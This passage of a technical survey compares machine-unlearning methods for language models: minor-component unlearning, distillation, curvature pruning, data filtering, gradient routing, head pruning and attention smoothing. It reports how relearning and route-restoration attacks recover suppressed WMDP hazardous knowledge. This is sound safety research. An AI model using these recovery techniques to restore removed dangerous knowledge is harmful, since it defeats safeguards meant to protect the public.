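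Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change in minor components. A simplified model of training gives a formula for the share of the change that relearning reverses:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along component $k$, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a positive constant. If a dominant component has 100 times the variance of a minor one, relearning that undoes 90% of the change in the dominant component undoes only 2.3% of the change in the minor one.

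Dominant components carry features common to many texts, such as topic and syntax, so training on almost any related text pulls them back towards their old values. Minor components carry features specific to individual examples, which pull them in different directions.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the dominant part of an activation before computing the unlearning loss:

$$P(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle\,v_k$$

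The vector $v_0$ points along the average activation, and the other $v_k$ are the largest principal components. Because the loss excludes these directions, training has to disrupt the forget set through the minor ones. In the main experiments, $K$ was 8 or 32, out of 4,096 dimensions.

Xiao and colleagues added MCU to existing methods and evaluated the results with Deeb and Roger's test, which retrains a model on some of the forgotten facts and then tests it on the others. "MLP Breaking" trains feed-forward outputs to point away from their original directions. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes dominant directions from the weight updates, whereas MCU removes them from the loss. The table shows accuracy on the facts left out of retraining, where guessing gives 25%. The Years set contains questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

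| Method | WMDP computer security | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

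The last row is impressive, especially because general knowledge barely declined. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 65.1 to between 63.8 and 64.7. But most of the gain comes from CIR. Without it, MCU lowered relearned accuracy by only one to four points, and on computer security, SAM with CIR did better than MCU with CIR.

Two control experiments support the explanation. When Xiao and colleagues removed middle-ranking or random directions from the loss instead of the dominant ones, relearned accuracy on computer security was about 37%, no better than with CIR alone. In a harsher test, they trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on 80% of the facts. For a model unlearned with gradient ascent, this raised accuracy on the remaining computer-security questions from 25.2% to 58.6%, fully restoring the original performance. With CIR and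 MCU, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7%.

This is good evidence that the depth of forgetting depends on the method, but weaker evidence that knowledge was removed. By Xiao and colleagues' own formula, 100 times as much relearning would undo 90% of the change in the minor component too. They argue that this wouldn't happen in practice because different examples would pull the model in conflicting directions, but a search that didn't rely on related examples might not face that obstacle. They leave rounding and adversarial prompts to future work.

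### Moving the behaviour into new weights

Kodama and colleagues found that distillation into a new network removed a pattern that gradient ascent had merely inhibited, but their networks had only two layers. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison in language models.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then set out to remove the Korean. They also trained an ideal model on the English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the ideal model's predictions on both languages. One student started as a copy of the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. Both learned to match the ideal model almost perfectly.

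When the experimenters then trained all three models on Korean, the student that had once been bilingual learned it much faster than the others. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the ideal model. The same pattern appeared in models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore behave almost identically while only one keeps a head start from its earlier training, and even a perfect result on a behavioural test would not reveal the difference. This raises a doubt about attention smoothing, because its student also starts as a copy of the original model.

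In practice, nobody has an ideal model to imitate, so Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They suppressed a model's knowledge of Korean with an existing method, such as maximum entropy or RMU, and distilled the result into a model with random weights. The new model resisted relearning far better than its teacher, in some cases nearly as well as a model that had never been trained on Korean. Results were worse when the teacher was worse. On arithmetic, RMU left 62% accuracy on the skills to be kept and 6.8% on those to be removed, compared with 80% and 1.3% for maximum entropy, and the student trained from the RMU model was less robust.

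There is a good theoretical reason to expect this. If the starting weights are random, everything the student learns about a fact $Y$ must come from the training texts $D$ or from the teacher's predictions $O$ on them:

$$I(\phi;Y)\le I(O,D;Y)$$

where $\phi$ is the student's final weights. Information that the teacher's weights hold but its predictions never reveal can't reach the student. This is the reverse of the usual problem. Hiding a fact from the output is not enough in the original model, but it can be enough in a teacher whose weights the developer then throws away.

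The bound isn't zero, however. If the teacher gives Nikolai Abilov's true birthday slightly more probability than other dates, the student can learn that preference. The texts used for distillation can also leak information. Lee and colleagues distilled on unlabelled training data that included the material to be forgotten, and when a date appears in a text, the teacher may predict it again a few lines later.

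Training a new model from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation, a method they call UNDO:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

$N$ is random noise, so with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, each new weight is 0.4 times the old one plus 0.06 times a random number. More damage made the model more resistant to relearning but took longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

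On WMDP, a more realistic task, UNDO made Gemma-2-2B more resistant to relearning but lowered its general knowledge score by 4.88%. Other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained too little, because the repair used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

They also used $\alpha=0.25$ and no noise in that experiment, so the "damage" just multiplied every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 reverses that step, so it can't have removed information by itself. Any removal must have happened in the training afterwards, and the guarantee that comes with random starting weights no longer applies.

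### Deleting the weights that recite

A more direct approach is to find the part of the weights that stores memorised text and delete it. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) identifies that part by curvature, or how sharply a model's error rises when its weights move in a given direction.

Curvature tends to be high for a single memorised passage, since a small change in the weights can break the exact recitation. Averaged over many texts, though, it tends to be lower for the directions that serve one passage than for those that many texts share. Suppose all of 1,000 texts rely on one direction, each with a curvature of 1, and one of them, a memorised passage, also relies on a second direction with a curvature of 50. The average curvature is 1 for the shared direction and 0.05 for the other. Deleting the directions with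 the lowest average curvature should therefore harm recitation more than general skill.

Merullo and colleagues split each feed-forward matrix $W$ into simple components:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^{\top},\qquad \text{curvature of component } (i,j)\approx\lambda_i\mu_j$$

The number $\mu_j$ measures how strongly ordinary text activates the input direction $v_j$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the error responds to the output direction $u_i$. The researchers kept the components with the highest curvature, enough to make up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They edited two feed-forward matrices in each of three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public.

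The edited model recited 3.4% of memorised training passages exactly, down from 99.9%. For famous historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method, which uses examples to learn which weights to switch off, did almost as well on the training passages but left 60% of the quotations intact. The curvature method does not need a list of texts to forget, although the experimenters used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

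The edit damaged mathematics and factual recall more than other abilities. The edited model performed at 95% to 106% of its original level on logical reasoning and 93% to 99% on questions that came with the relevant text. On factual questions without a text it performed at 74% to 86%, and on mathematics at only 66% to 74%. In one word problem about sheep, it reasoned correctly until the last line, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

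Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% on the names of companies' chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities. This suggests that the method could weaken an obscure fact like Abilov's birthday, but it offers no way to target one author, so it would weaken many other obscure facts too.

The method deletes parts of the weights, but it may not remove a passage entirely, because other layers could hold the same passage or enough of it to rebuild the rest. When Merullo and colleagues varied where in a passage the prompt began, the average run of correctly recited tokens rose from 6.6 to 13.3. They write that they "make no claims about fully removing memories" and expect that further training could bring memorised text back.

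### Filtering the training data

None of these problems arises if the model never learns the material. The practical questions are whether a developer can filter a huge body of text well enough and what else the model loses.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtered to keep out the kind of biology that WMDP tests. The first filter searched every document for terms on a list. Documents with at least two of these terms, about 8.4% of the main training data, went to a small language model that classified their content as unwanted or not. A stricter version skipped this check and discarded all of these documents.

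Filtering took little computing power. The second check used an estimated 0.83% as much as training did, and the whole filtering process ran in about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, even though they deliberately erred toward filtering too much. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the unwanted topics. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps, and O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering did more than ten times better than the best of these methods they tested.

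Filtering gives the strongest resistance to relearning among these approaches because further training has to teach the model the subject, rather than just uncover old knowledge as it would in a suppressed model.

These were modest models, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the WMDP biology questions. Filtering also can't remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained, so a developer who receives a complaint about Abilov's biography after training would have to retrain the model from scratch.

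### Confining knowledge to spare weights

Gradient routing is a compromise between filtering and deletion, which Alex Cloud, one of Lee and colleagues, proposed with others in 2024. The model still trains on the unwanted data, but that data may change only certain weights. In its simplest form, the update for a training example $x$ is

$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\;m(x)\odot\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(x)$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on the example, $\eta$ is the size of the step and $m(x)$ is a mask with a one for each weight that the example may change and a zero for every other. A biography of Abilov would get a mask that is zero everywhere except in a small reserved block. After training, the developer can delete the block for users who shouldn't have the information, or leave it in place for those who should.

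If the masks were perfect, the other weights would never receive an update from the biography. The biography could still influence them indirectly, because the reserved block affects the model's errors on other texts and therefore the updates those texts produce. Deleting the block will damage other abilities if the rest of the model has come to rely on it. As with filtering, the developer must decide what to isolate before training begins.

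Missed labels may do less harm with routing than with filtering. If a text about Abilov is left unlabeled but the reserved block already helps to predict it, the model's error on the text is small, and so is the update to the other weights. A filtered model has no such block, so it learns more from the missed text.

### Training without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, went further and tried to keep out facts about all named people, places and organisations. Before training, software replaced each name with a numbered placeholder such as PERSON184. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document but got an unrelated one in the next. The software left dates and numbers in the text. If PERSON184 replaced Abilov, for example, a model could read that PERSON184 was born on 7 February 1952, but it would have nothing to connect the date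 with Abilov or with other documents about him.

The table compares two models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, one with names and one without. LAMA and SQuAD are sets of factual questions, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | Ordinary model | Model trained without names |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, no text supplied | 33.8 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, no text supplied | 27.5 | 1.9 |
| LAMA, relevant text supplied | 38.9 | 45.6 |
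| SQuAD, relevant text supplied | 49.8 | 56.7 |

The model without names lost nearly all its ability to answer from memory and became better at answering from a text. It also did better on common-sense questions, scoring 48.3 against 43.1 on one test. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such training makes a model rely on evidence instead of recall. Part of the gain in answering from a text could arise because the right answer may be easier to copy when each placeholder is a single token, while a real name may take several.

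The low scores in the first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem that the model lacks the facts. The software also masks names in the test questions, so a question becomes something like "Where was PERSON184 born?", which nobody could answer without a text. A model could contain facts about Abilov and still fail that question. The way the training data was made is better evidence that the facts are absent. The main experiments cover recall, reading, search and the reliability of the model's confidence, but not relearning.

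The method also has drawbacks that the scores don't measure. The developer has to run name-recognition software over the whole training set and again on every question. The method also keeps out knowledge of everybody, so it suits a system that always has documents to consult but not a general assistant that must forget one person.

### Knowledge from the prompt and missing labels

Critics of filtering point out that a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed that their filtered models, which lacked the unwanted biology knowledge, could still use it when the experimenters supplied it, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its hidden states when it processes harmful text, helped prevent this. But no defence they tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that combined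 further training with supplied documents.

A model can still use knowledge that was removed or kept out of its weights if the prompt supplies it. This is a serious limit for anyone worried about misuse, but it isn't evidence that the knowledge was in the weights. If a user pastes in Abilov's biography and asks for his birthday, the model can take the answer from the prompt. Cohen and colleagues treat this ability as the main attraction of their method.

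Missing labels are a more damaging objection because they let the information itself back into the weights. A keyword filter misses any document that discusses a subject in other words. In Cohen and colleagues' training data, the software missed 10% to 13% of the mentions of names. At that rate, 100 to 130 mentions of someone named 1,000 times would remain. Cohen and colleagues also note that a description can identify a person without naming them, so a sentence about the birthplace of a country's 44th president still reveals a fact about that president.

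They expect the missed names to matter little, because these tend to be rare and account for a small share of what a model learns. That is reasonable if the aim is to make a model depend on documents in general. For privacy, though, rare names matter most, because a private person who wants to be forgotten is likely to have one. A search for that exact name would catch most of what the software missed, but only if the person made the request before training.

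## Whether attention holds the memory or only fetches it

Attention smoothing can remove a fact only if it changes the weights that store the fact. Suppose the feed-forward layers store Nikolai Abilov's birthday, and attention only fetches it, first by combining the parts of his name and later by moving the result to the end of the prompt. Flattening attention would then disrupt retrieval but leave the birthday stored in the feed-forward layers. But Geva and colleagues found that some attention heads encode facts in their own matrices, so changing those heads might erase some of the model's knowledge.

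### Raising the temperature, switching heads off, training a student

Raising the attention temperature while a model runs leaves every weight unchanged, and setting $\tau$ back to 1 restores the original model exactly. Switching off attention heads by multiplying their outputs by zero is also reversible, as long as the developer keeps the heads' matrices. Deleting those matrices makes the change permanent, but the other weights still hold whatever they held before. Under the information standard, neither intervention removes anything as long as the weights stay the same.

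Training a student to imitate the flattened model does change the weights, so here the question is open. Perfect imitation doesn't require the student to lose anything, though. A model computes its queries $Q$ by multiplying hidden states by a matrix $W_Q$, so dividing $W_Q$ by $\tau$ has the same effect as raising the temperature:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{(Q/\tau)K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

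Dividing all of the student's query matrices by 2.3, with no other change, would make it match the smoothed teacher on every text and give it a forgetting loss of zero. Multiplying the matrices by 2.3 would then restore Abilov's whole biography.

A real student can't take this shortcut, because the retain loss penalises blurred answers about other authors. It could instead change the stored content, or weaken attention to the forgotten names only, which would leave the feed-forward layers untouched.

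### What attention is able to store

Attention can store associations in principle. *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers* (2023) proves that, under certain assumptions about the input, the number of examples a single attention layer can memorise grows at least in proportion to

$$H\cdot\min(n,d_h)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $n$ the length of the context and $d_h$ the size of a key. Different heads take charge of different examples. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024), models with no feed-forward layers at all also memorised associations, and their accuracy rose linearly with the number of weights.

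But a model with feed-forward layers may rely on them more than on attention to store memories. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to memorise 262,144 random pairings of 9 bits each, while freezing different parts of the models at their random starting values.

| Part frozen | Accuracy | Bits stored per trainable weight |
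|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.98 |
| Query and key matrices | 69% | 2.25 |
| The whole attention pattern, random and the same for every input | 67% | 2.18 |
| Feed-forward layers | 19% | 1.13 |

Freezing the feed-forward layers halves the number of trainable weights, which explains some of the lost accuracy, but each remaining weight also stored much less. By contrast, a model with frozen queries and keys, whose attention pattern ignored the input, still memorised two thirds of the pairs. Dong and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers do most of the memorising and that attention works together with them. However, the model with frozen queries and keys could still train its value matrices, so its attention layers may have stored some of the pairs. Arbitrary pairs of numbers are also simpler than facts about an author whose name the model must first assemble from fragments.

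Dinh and colleagues compare keys to an index and values to stored content, and they tested this comparison on larger models. They paired prompts of equal length that had different answers, then replaced one prompt's keys or values with the other's until the model had produced its first token. With the wrong keys, the models answered correctly only about 30% to 40% of the time, but they didn't switch to the other prompt's answer. Replacing the values made them switch in 50% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Replacing both made every model give the other answer every time.

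The last result is close to inevitable, since a token that attends only to the other prompt's keys and values is more or less processing the other prompt. The result for values is more interesting, but it doesn't show that attention is the long-term store. The value vector for "Abilov" can carry Astana because an earlier feed-forward layer put Astana into the hidden state from which the vector is computed, as one would expect if attention only fetches the memory.

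### Switching off heads

If capacity grows with the number of heads, a model with fewer heads should recite less. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested this by looking for heads that a model could do without. They gave each head a gate that was either open or closed, froze all the model's weights, and trained only the gates:

$$\mathcal{L}=\max\big(0,\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{gated}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}-\log r\big)+\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$$

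Here $\alpha_{l,h}$ is a learned number for head $h$ in layer $l$, and the gate is open when $\sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$ exceeds 0.5. The sum slightly penalises open gates. The other term penalises the gated model if its error on ordinary text exceeds $r$ times the original model's. The researchers set $r=1$, so any increase was penalised. They trained one set of gates on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and another on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The objective does not refer to memorised text, so it selects heads for being dispensable, whether or not they recite such text.

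A sequence counted as memorised if the model, given its first $k$ tokens, reproduced the next $k$ exactly under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The table shows results for the WikiText gates at $k=32$. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The random rows are averages over five random choices of the same number of heads.

| Model | Heads switched off | Perplexity | Sequences recited |
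|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | None of 1,200 | 10.08 | 5,540 |
| | 729 selected | 9.16 | 473 |
| | 729 random | 146.82 | 330 |
| Pythia-2.8B | None of 1,024 | 7.56 | 20,000 |
| | 396 selected | 7.32 | 2,875 |
| | 396 random | 18.30 | 4,326 |
| Pythia-6.9B | None of 1,024 | 6.90 | 20,000 |
| | 374 selected | 6.73 | 3,500 |
| | 374 random | 17.20 | 4,751 |

After pruning, GPT-2 XL lost more than 90% of its recitation and predicted Wikipedia slightly better. That improvement may not hold on other text, because the gates were trained on the same kind of text and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro report results for each pruned model only on the benchmark used to select its heads. They didn't test factual recall.

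The random control shows that the choice of heads matters a great deal for fluency, but it seems to matter much less for recitation. In Pythia-2.8B, random pruning left somewhat more sequences intact than selective pruning at $k=32$, and slightly fewer at $k=50$ (4,661 against 4,770). Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro infer that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism. Another reading is that exact recitation is fragile, so any large disturbance will stop it, wherever the text is stored.

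The control for GPT-2 XL also has a problem. The random counts for $k=16$, 32 and 50 are 140, 330 and 910 in both the WikiText experiment, which turns off 729 heads, and the LAMBADA experiment, which turns off 558. Averages over different random selections are unlikely to match three times by chance, so at least one set is probably a copying error. The Pythia controls differ between the two experiments and are safer to rely on.

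Their measurements of attention are more directly relevant to smoothing. They called attention saturated when more than 95% of a token's attention weight went to a single position. This happened 1.76 times as often on memorised text as on other text in GPT-2 XL, and 1.40 times as often in Pythia-2.8B. After pruning, the ratios fell to 1.32 and 1.22.

The surviving heads also spread their attention more widely. On memorised text, the average entropy per head in GPT-2 XL rose from 1.27 to 3.53. The gates may have closed the sharpest heads, but that could explain only part of the rise. All 1,200 heads had a total entropy of 1,528 before pruning, and because entropy is never negative, the 471 that survived could not have had more than that between them. After pruning, they had about 1,664. Removing heads must therefore have flattened the attention of those that were left, even without an increase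 in temperature.

This fits the premise of attention smoothing, that recitation goes with sharp attention and fades when attention flattens, but it is still a correlation. Memorised passages are often easy to predict, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did not compare them with equally predictable passages that the model hadn't memorised. They also found that pruning halved the gap between the model's top two logits on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86, while on other text the gap fell only from 2.02 to 1.76. But they averaged over the tokens the model generated. Once a pruned model departs from the memorised passage, it is generating ordinary text, where the gap is normally about 2, so the smaller gap could be a result of the failed recitation rather than its cause.

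The pruned GPT-2 XL still recited 5.6% of sequences with 16-token prompts, 8.5% with 32 and 23% with 50, although the longer prompts also required a longer exact continuation. This hints that the passages are still reachable, since a fuller cue would help if the memory were intact and merely hard to fetch. The evidence is only suggestive, because the sets of sequences differ somewhat between lengths and the Pythia models show no such trend.

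In any case, the pruning leaves the weights intact. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe it as "an inference-time mitigation rather than unlearning", and warn that other decoding methods or longer prompts might still recover the text. They leave it to future work to examine the feed-forward layers, which may carry their own memory signal.

### Bypassing whole layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, replaced the attention pattern with the identity matrix in one layer at a time, so that each token in that layer attended only to itself. This stops information from moving between tokens in that layer, but the feed-forward part still works as usual. They tested six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights, using passages that the models could recite.

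In GPT-Neo 1.3B, which has 24 layers, bypassing attention in one of the last layers (from about the 18th on) sharply reduced recitation and barely affected most benchmark scores. Bypassing it in an early layer also stopped recitation, but the model then produced incoherent text and did no better than chance on the benchmarks. Larger models were less affected by bypassing a single layer. When the researchers bypassed attention in a quarter of the layers at once, exact recitation fell almost to zero in every model, and other abilities suffered least when it was the last quarter. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in deep layers is "primarily responsible for memorization". Like the pruning study, theirs used only greedy decoding and did not examine feed-forward layers.

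Bypassing and smoothing have opposite effects on attention entropy. Bypassing puts all of a token's weight on one position, so the entropy is zero, whereas smoothing with an infinite temperature gives the highest possible entropy. Since both disrupt recall, sharp attention can't be the memory itself. Both also prevent a head from selecting the earlier token it needs, which seems much more like a failure to fetch than a loss of memory.

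Menta and colleagues also explain why early layers are so sensitive. If $v$ is a layer's normal output at the last token and $v'$ its output with attention bypassed, then

$$\|v'-v\|\;\le\;(1+\|W\|)\,M\,(1-\alpha_n)+\text{approximation error}$$

where $W$ is a linear approximation of the feed-forward part, $M$ is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's, and $\alpha_n$ is the weight the last token already gave itself. If $\alpha_n$ is close to 1, there is little to lose. A difference that arises in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can enlarge it. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it allows for greater damage from early layers without proving that it occurs. And because the models collapsed, the experiment can't rule out that early attention matters for memory as well.

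### Early layers for facts, late layers for passages?

Zare Zade and colleagues located the effect elsewhere. They smoothed one layer at a time, at a temperature of 3, and measured how improbable the correct tokens became. Improbability rose most clearly when they smoothed a layer from 3 to 8, and it rose much more for factual tokens than for grammatical ones. They then built a teacher with smoothing only in layers 6 to 8. On the task of forgetting 20 TOFU authors, this teacher's student scored 76.9 for forgetting and 70.9 for utility, compared with 78.2 and 73.3 when every layer was smoothed.

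They see this as consistent with earlier findings, including those of Meng and colleagues, that factual knowledge is stored in shallow layers. But Meng and colleagues traced recall mainly to feed-forward layers and found that attention contributed little at the subject's name. Early attention could still matter because the model has to combine the fragments of Abilov's name before a feed-forward layer can identify him. If early attention blurs those fragments, the feed-forward layer gets a poor input. Smoothing would then make the fact unreachable without changing the part of the model that stores it.

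This may mean that, to some extent, facts depend on early attention and verbatim passages on late attention, since a passage gives the model a long exact context to look back on, while a question about an author gives it little more than a name. But Geva and colleagues found that attention in the upper layers also extracts facts, so one would expect interference there to hurt recall of both.

Much of the difference between the two groups' results probably comes from how they measured recall. Menta and colleagues let the models write freely, so one wrong token can change everything after it. Zare Zade and colleagues supplied the correct answer up to each token and averaged the loss over tokens. Suppose that interference in a late layer lowers the probability of one token in a 50-token passage from 0.9 to 0.3 without affecting the other 49. The free recitation fails if another token is now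 more likely, but the average negative log-likelihood rises by only $\ln(3)/50$, or about 0.02, which would hardly show on a graph.

The interventions also differ in strength. In the earlier example of a head that gives Abilov's name 92% of its attention, a temperature of 3 reduces that share to 53%, while the identity matrix reduces it to zero. Under the temperature change, a late head could well deliver a weakened answer that remains the model's top prediction.

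The two studies agree that disturbing early attention does the most damage, but they disagree about late layers, where their methods are hardest to compare. A proper test, which neither group ran, would apply both interventions to every layer of one model, use both facts and passages, and score all the results the same way.

### Cutting selected routes

For each book that a model could recite, Dinh and colleagues collected 20 keywords, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, and set the attention keys of those words to zero, usually in one to four heads. For comparison, they did the same to random words. Zeroing the keys of the keywords generally impaired recitation more, except in the two Llama 2 models. The difference was largest in OLMo 2 13B, where the researchers zeroed the keys in every head. Recitation dropped sharply with the keywords and barely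 changed with the random words.

A key of zero gives a score of zero, which the softmax still turns into some attention weight, so Dinh and colleagues aren't quite right to describe this as preventing any word from attending to the keywords. In the example of Abilov's name, the name's share of attention would fall from 92% to about 17%. This amounts to smoothing aimed at a single word. Recall is lost because the cue fails, since a head can still collect the word's value and the model's weights haven't changed.

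Chen and colleagues' method weakens attention from turning points in a text to earlier sensitive tokens. It changes the model permanently, but they freeze the original network and train only small additions to the attention matrices. The feed-forward weights therefore don't change, and if they hold any of the unwanted knowledge, this method can't have removed it.

The version of attention smoothing that Zare Zade and colleagues used on WMDP does the reverse, changing feed-forward weights in three layers and no attention weights. Both methods brought accuracy on the biology questions most of the way down to chance. Changing either attention or feed-forward weights seems to suppress much the same knowledge, so success with attention is no evidence that attention stored it. Hase and colleagues drew the same lesson about editing facts.

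Unlearning doesn't require flattening the attention pattern either. *SIEVE* (2026) describes a method for models that handle both images and text. The method suppresses what the attention values carry, and in tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the attention pattern looked much the same after unlearning as before.

### Putting the original parts back

If unlearning works by blocking a route, restoring the route should bring the knowledge back. Chen and colleagues tested this on their own method. While the unlearned model answered WMDP questions, they replaced the contributions of the weakened routes (each attention weight times its value) with those of the same routes in the original model. They also did the reverse, putting the weakened contributions into the original model.

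| Model | WMDP accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 58.6% |
| Original, with weakened routes | 36.4% |
| Original, with as many random routes replaced | 57.1% |
| Unlearned | 27.7% |
| Unlearned, with original routes | 47.2% |
| Unlearned, with as many random routes replaced | 28.8% |

Restoring the selected routes recovered about 63% of the lost accuracy, while general knowledge scores moved by about half a point. A model trained without the part of the loss that weakens the routes still fell to 47.8% accuracy, almost the same as the restored model's 47.2%. Restoring the routes therefore seems to undo practically everything that weakening them had achieved.

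An earlier paper, *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou and colleagues, 2024), tested attention separately from the two halves of the feed-forward layers. Its models, LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, had unlearned well-known concepts such as Harry Potter through DPO or a form of gradient ascent that protects a retain set. The researchers restored one kind of component at a time, in windows of five layers, and measured how far the model's scores for the next 30 tokens moved back towards the original's. On this recovery measure, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no improvement.

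- Restoring the vectors that the feed-forward layers add to the hidden state, which many researchers regard as the stored facts, gave a recovery below 0.001.
- Restoring the output of attention in middle or deep layers gave more than 0.3.
- Restoring the coefficients, which determine how strongly a feed-forward layer adds each of its vectors, gave 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers.
- Restoring attention and coefficients together gave a peak above 0.9.

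Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning left the stored vectors unchanged but altered how the model retrieves them. If this also holds for attention smoothing, the student model will still store Abilov's birthday but will have learned not to retrieve it. The effect also appears with whole layers. *Representational Inertia* (2026) reports that restoring one original layer in a model unlearned with RMU raised its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 30% to as much as 63%, close to the original 65%.

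All these experiments rely on a model that still has the knowledge, which limits what they prove. Xiang and colleagues steered with the same vectors for every question, but Chen and colleagues and Hong and colleagues restored activations that the original model had computed for the question being asked. Those activations may already contain the answer, or half of it, as in the two-weight model, where either weight alone is useless. The experiments are therefore good evidence about where unlearning acts, but weaker evidence that the unlearned weights hold the facts by themselves.

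### Testing a smoothed student

Zare Zade and colleagues report no such tests on their students, so the following are proposals.

The cleanest test would be to sharpen the student's attention. If the student learned to flatten its attention by the same factor as its teacher, running that attention at a temperature of $1/2.3$, or about 0.43, should reverse the change. The temperature is a single number that contains nothing about Abilov or the other authors, so if their birthdays came back, the information must have been in the student's weights. A model retrained without those authors and run at the same temperature would show how many birthdays to expect from guessing. Failure to recover the birthdays would prove much less, since the student might have weakened only certain links or learned to block the answer somewhere else.

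One could also restore the student's original attention matrices and keep its new feed-forward layers. If the student then recalled the facts, the result would be ambiguous, because the old matrices might hold some of the facts themselves. To check, one could put the same matrices into the retrained model, which is a close match because it started from the same Llama-2-7B. If the student named Abilov's birthday and the retrained model didn't, the student's feed-forward layers must have kept something that the retrained model never had.

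To test the feed-forward layers, one could look for Abilov's attributes at the last token of his name in both the original model and the student, as Geva and colleagues did for other subjects. If Kazakhstan and his genre still appeared there in the student, it would have kept the facts but lost the ability to move them to where it predicts the answer. If they didn't appear, the cause could still be that early attention no longer combines the tokens of his name. To check, one would have to take the original model's hidden state for the name from a layer before the attributes begin to appear, insert it into the student, and see whether the student's feed-forward layers then produce the attributes.

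## What a probe of hidden states can show

An unlearned model that declines to give Nikolai Abilov's birthday may still compute it in its middle layers. Researchers check for this with a probe, a small model trained to read the birthday from the hidden states. If the probe succeeds, unlearning may have only hidden the date. This evidence is not conclusive, because a probe can also succeed when the model has no knowledge of the date, and it can fail when the weights still store it.

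### Training and scoring a probe

The simplest probe is a logistic regression. The experimenter gives the model a statement such as "Nikolai Abilov was born on 7 February 1952", takes the hidden state $h$ of the last token at some layer, and computes

$$p=\sigma(w^{\top}h+b)$$

where $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the vector $w$ and the number $b$ on statements already labelled true or false, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The experimenter then scores the probe on other statements.

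*LUMOS* (2026) follows this recipe. It pairs each question with one right and one wrong answer, trains one probe per layer, and picks the layer with the highest AUROC on a separate set of development questions. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Picking the layer on the test questions would inflate the result, because one layer out of 32 may do well by luck. The final score is the average probability that the probe gives to correct answers. This score can mislead on its own, because a probe that gives 0.9 to every statement, true or false, would also score 0.9.

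Hidden states often contain more information than the output, even when nobody has tried to remove knowledge from the model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites probes that recovered sentence structure, factual associations, and the right answers to questions a model had answered wrongly.

### Probes that learn the answers themselves

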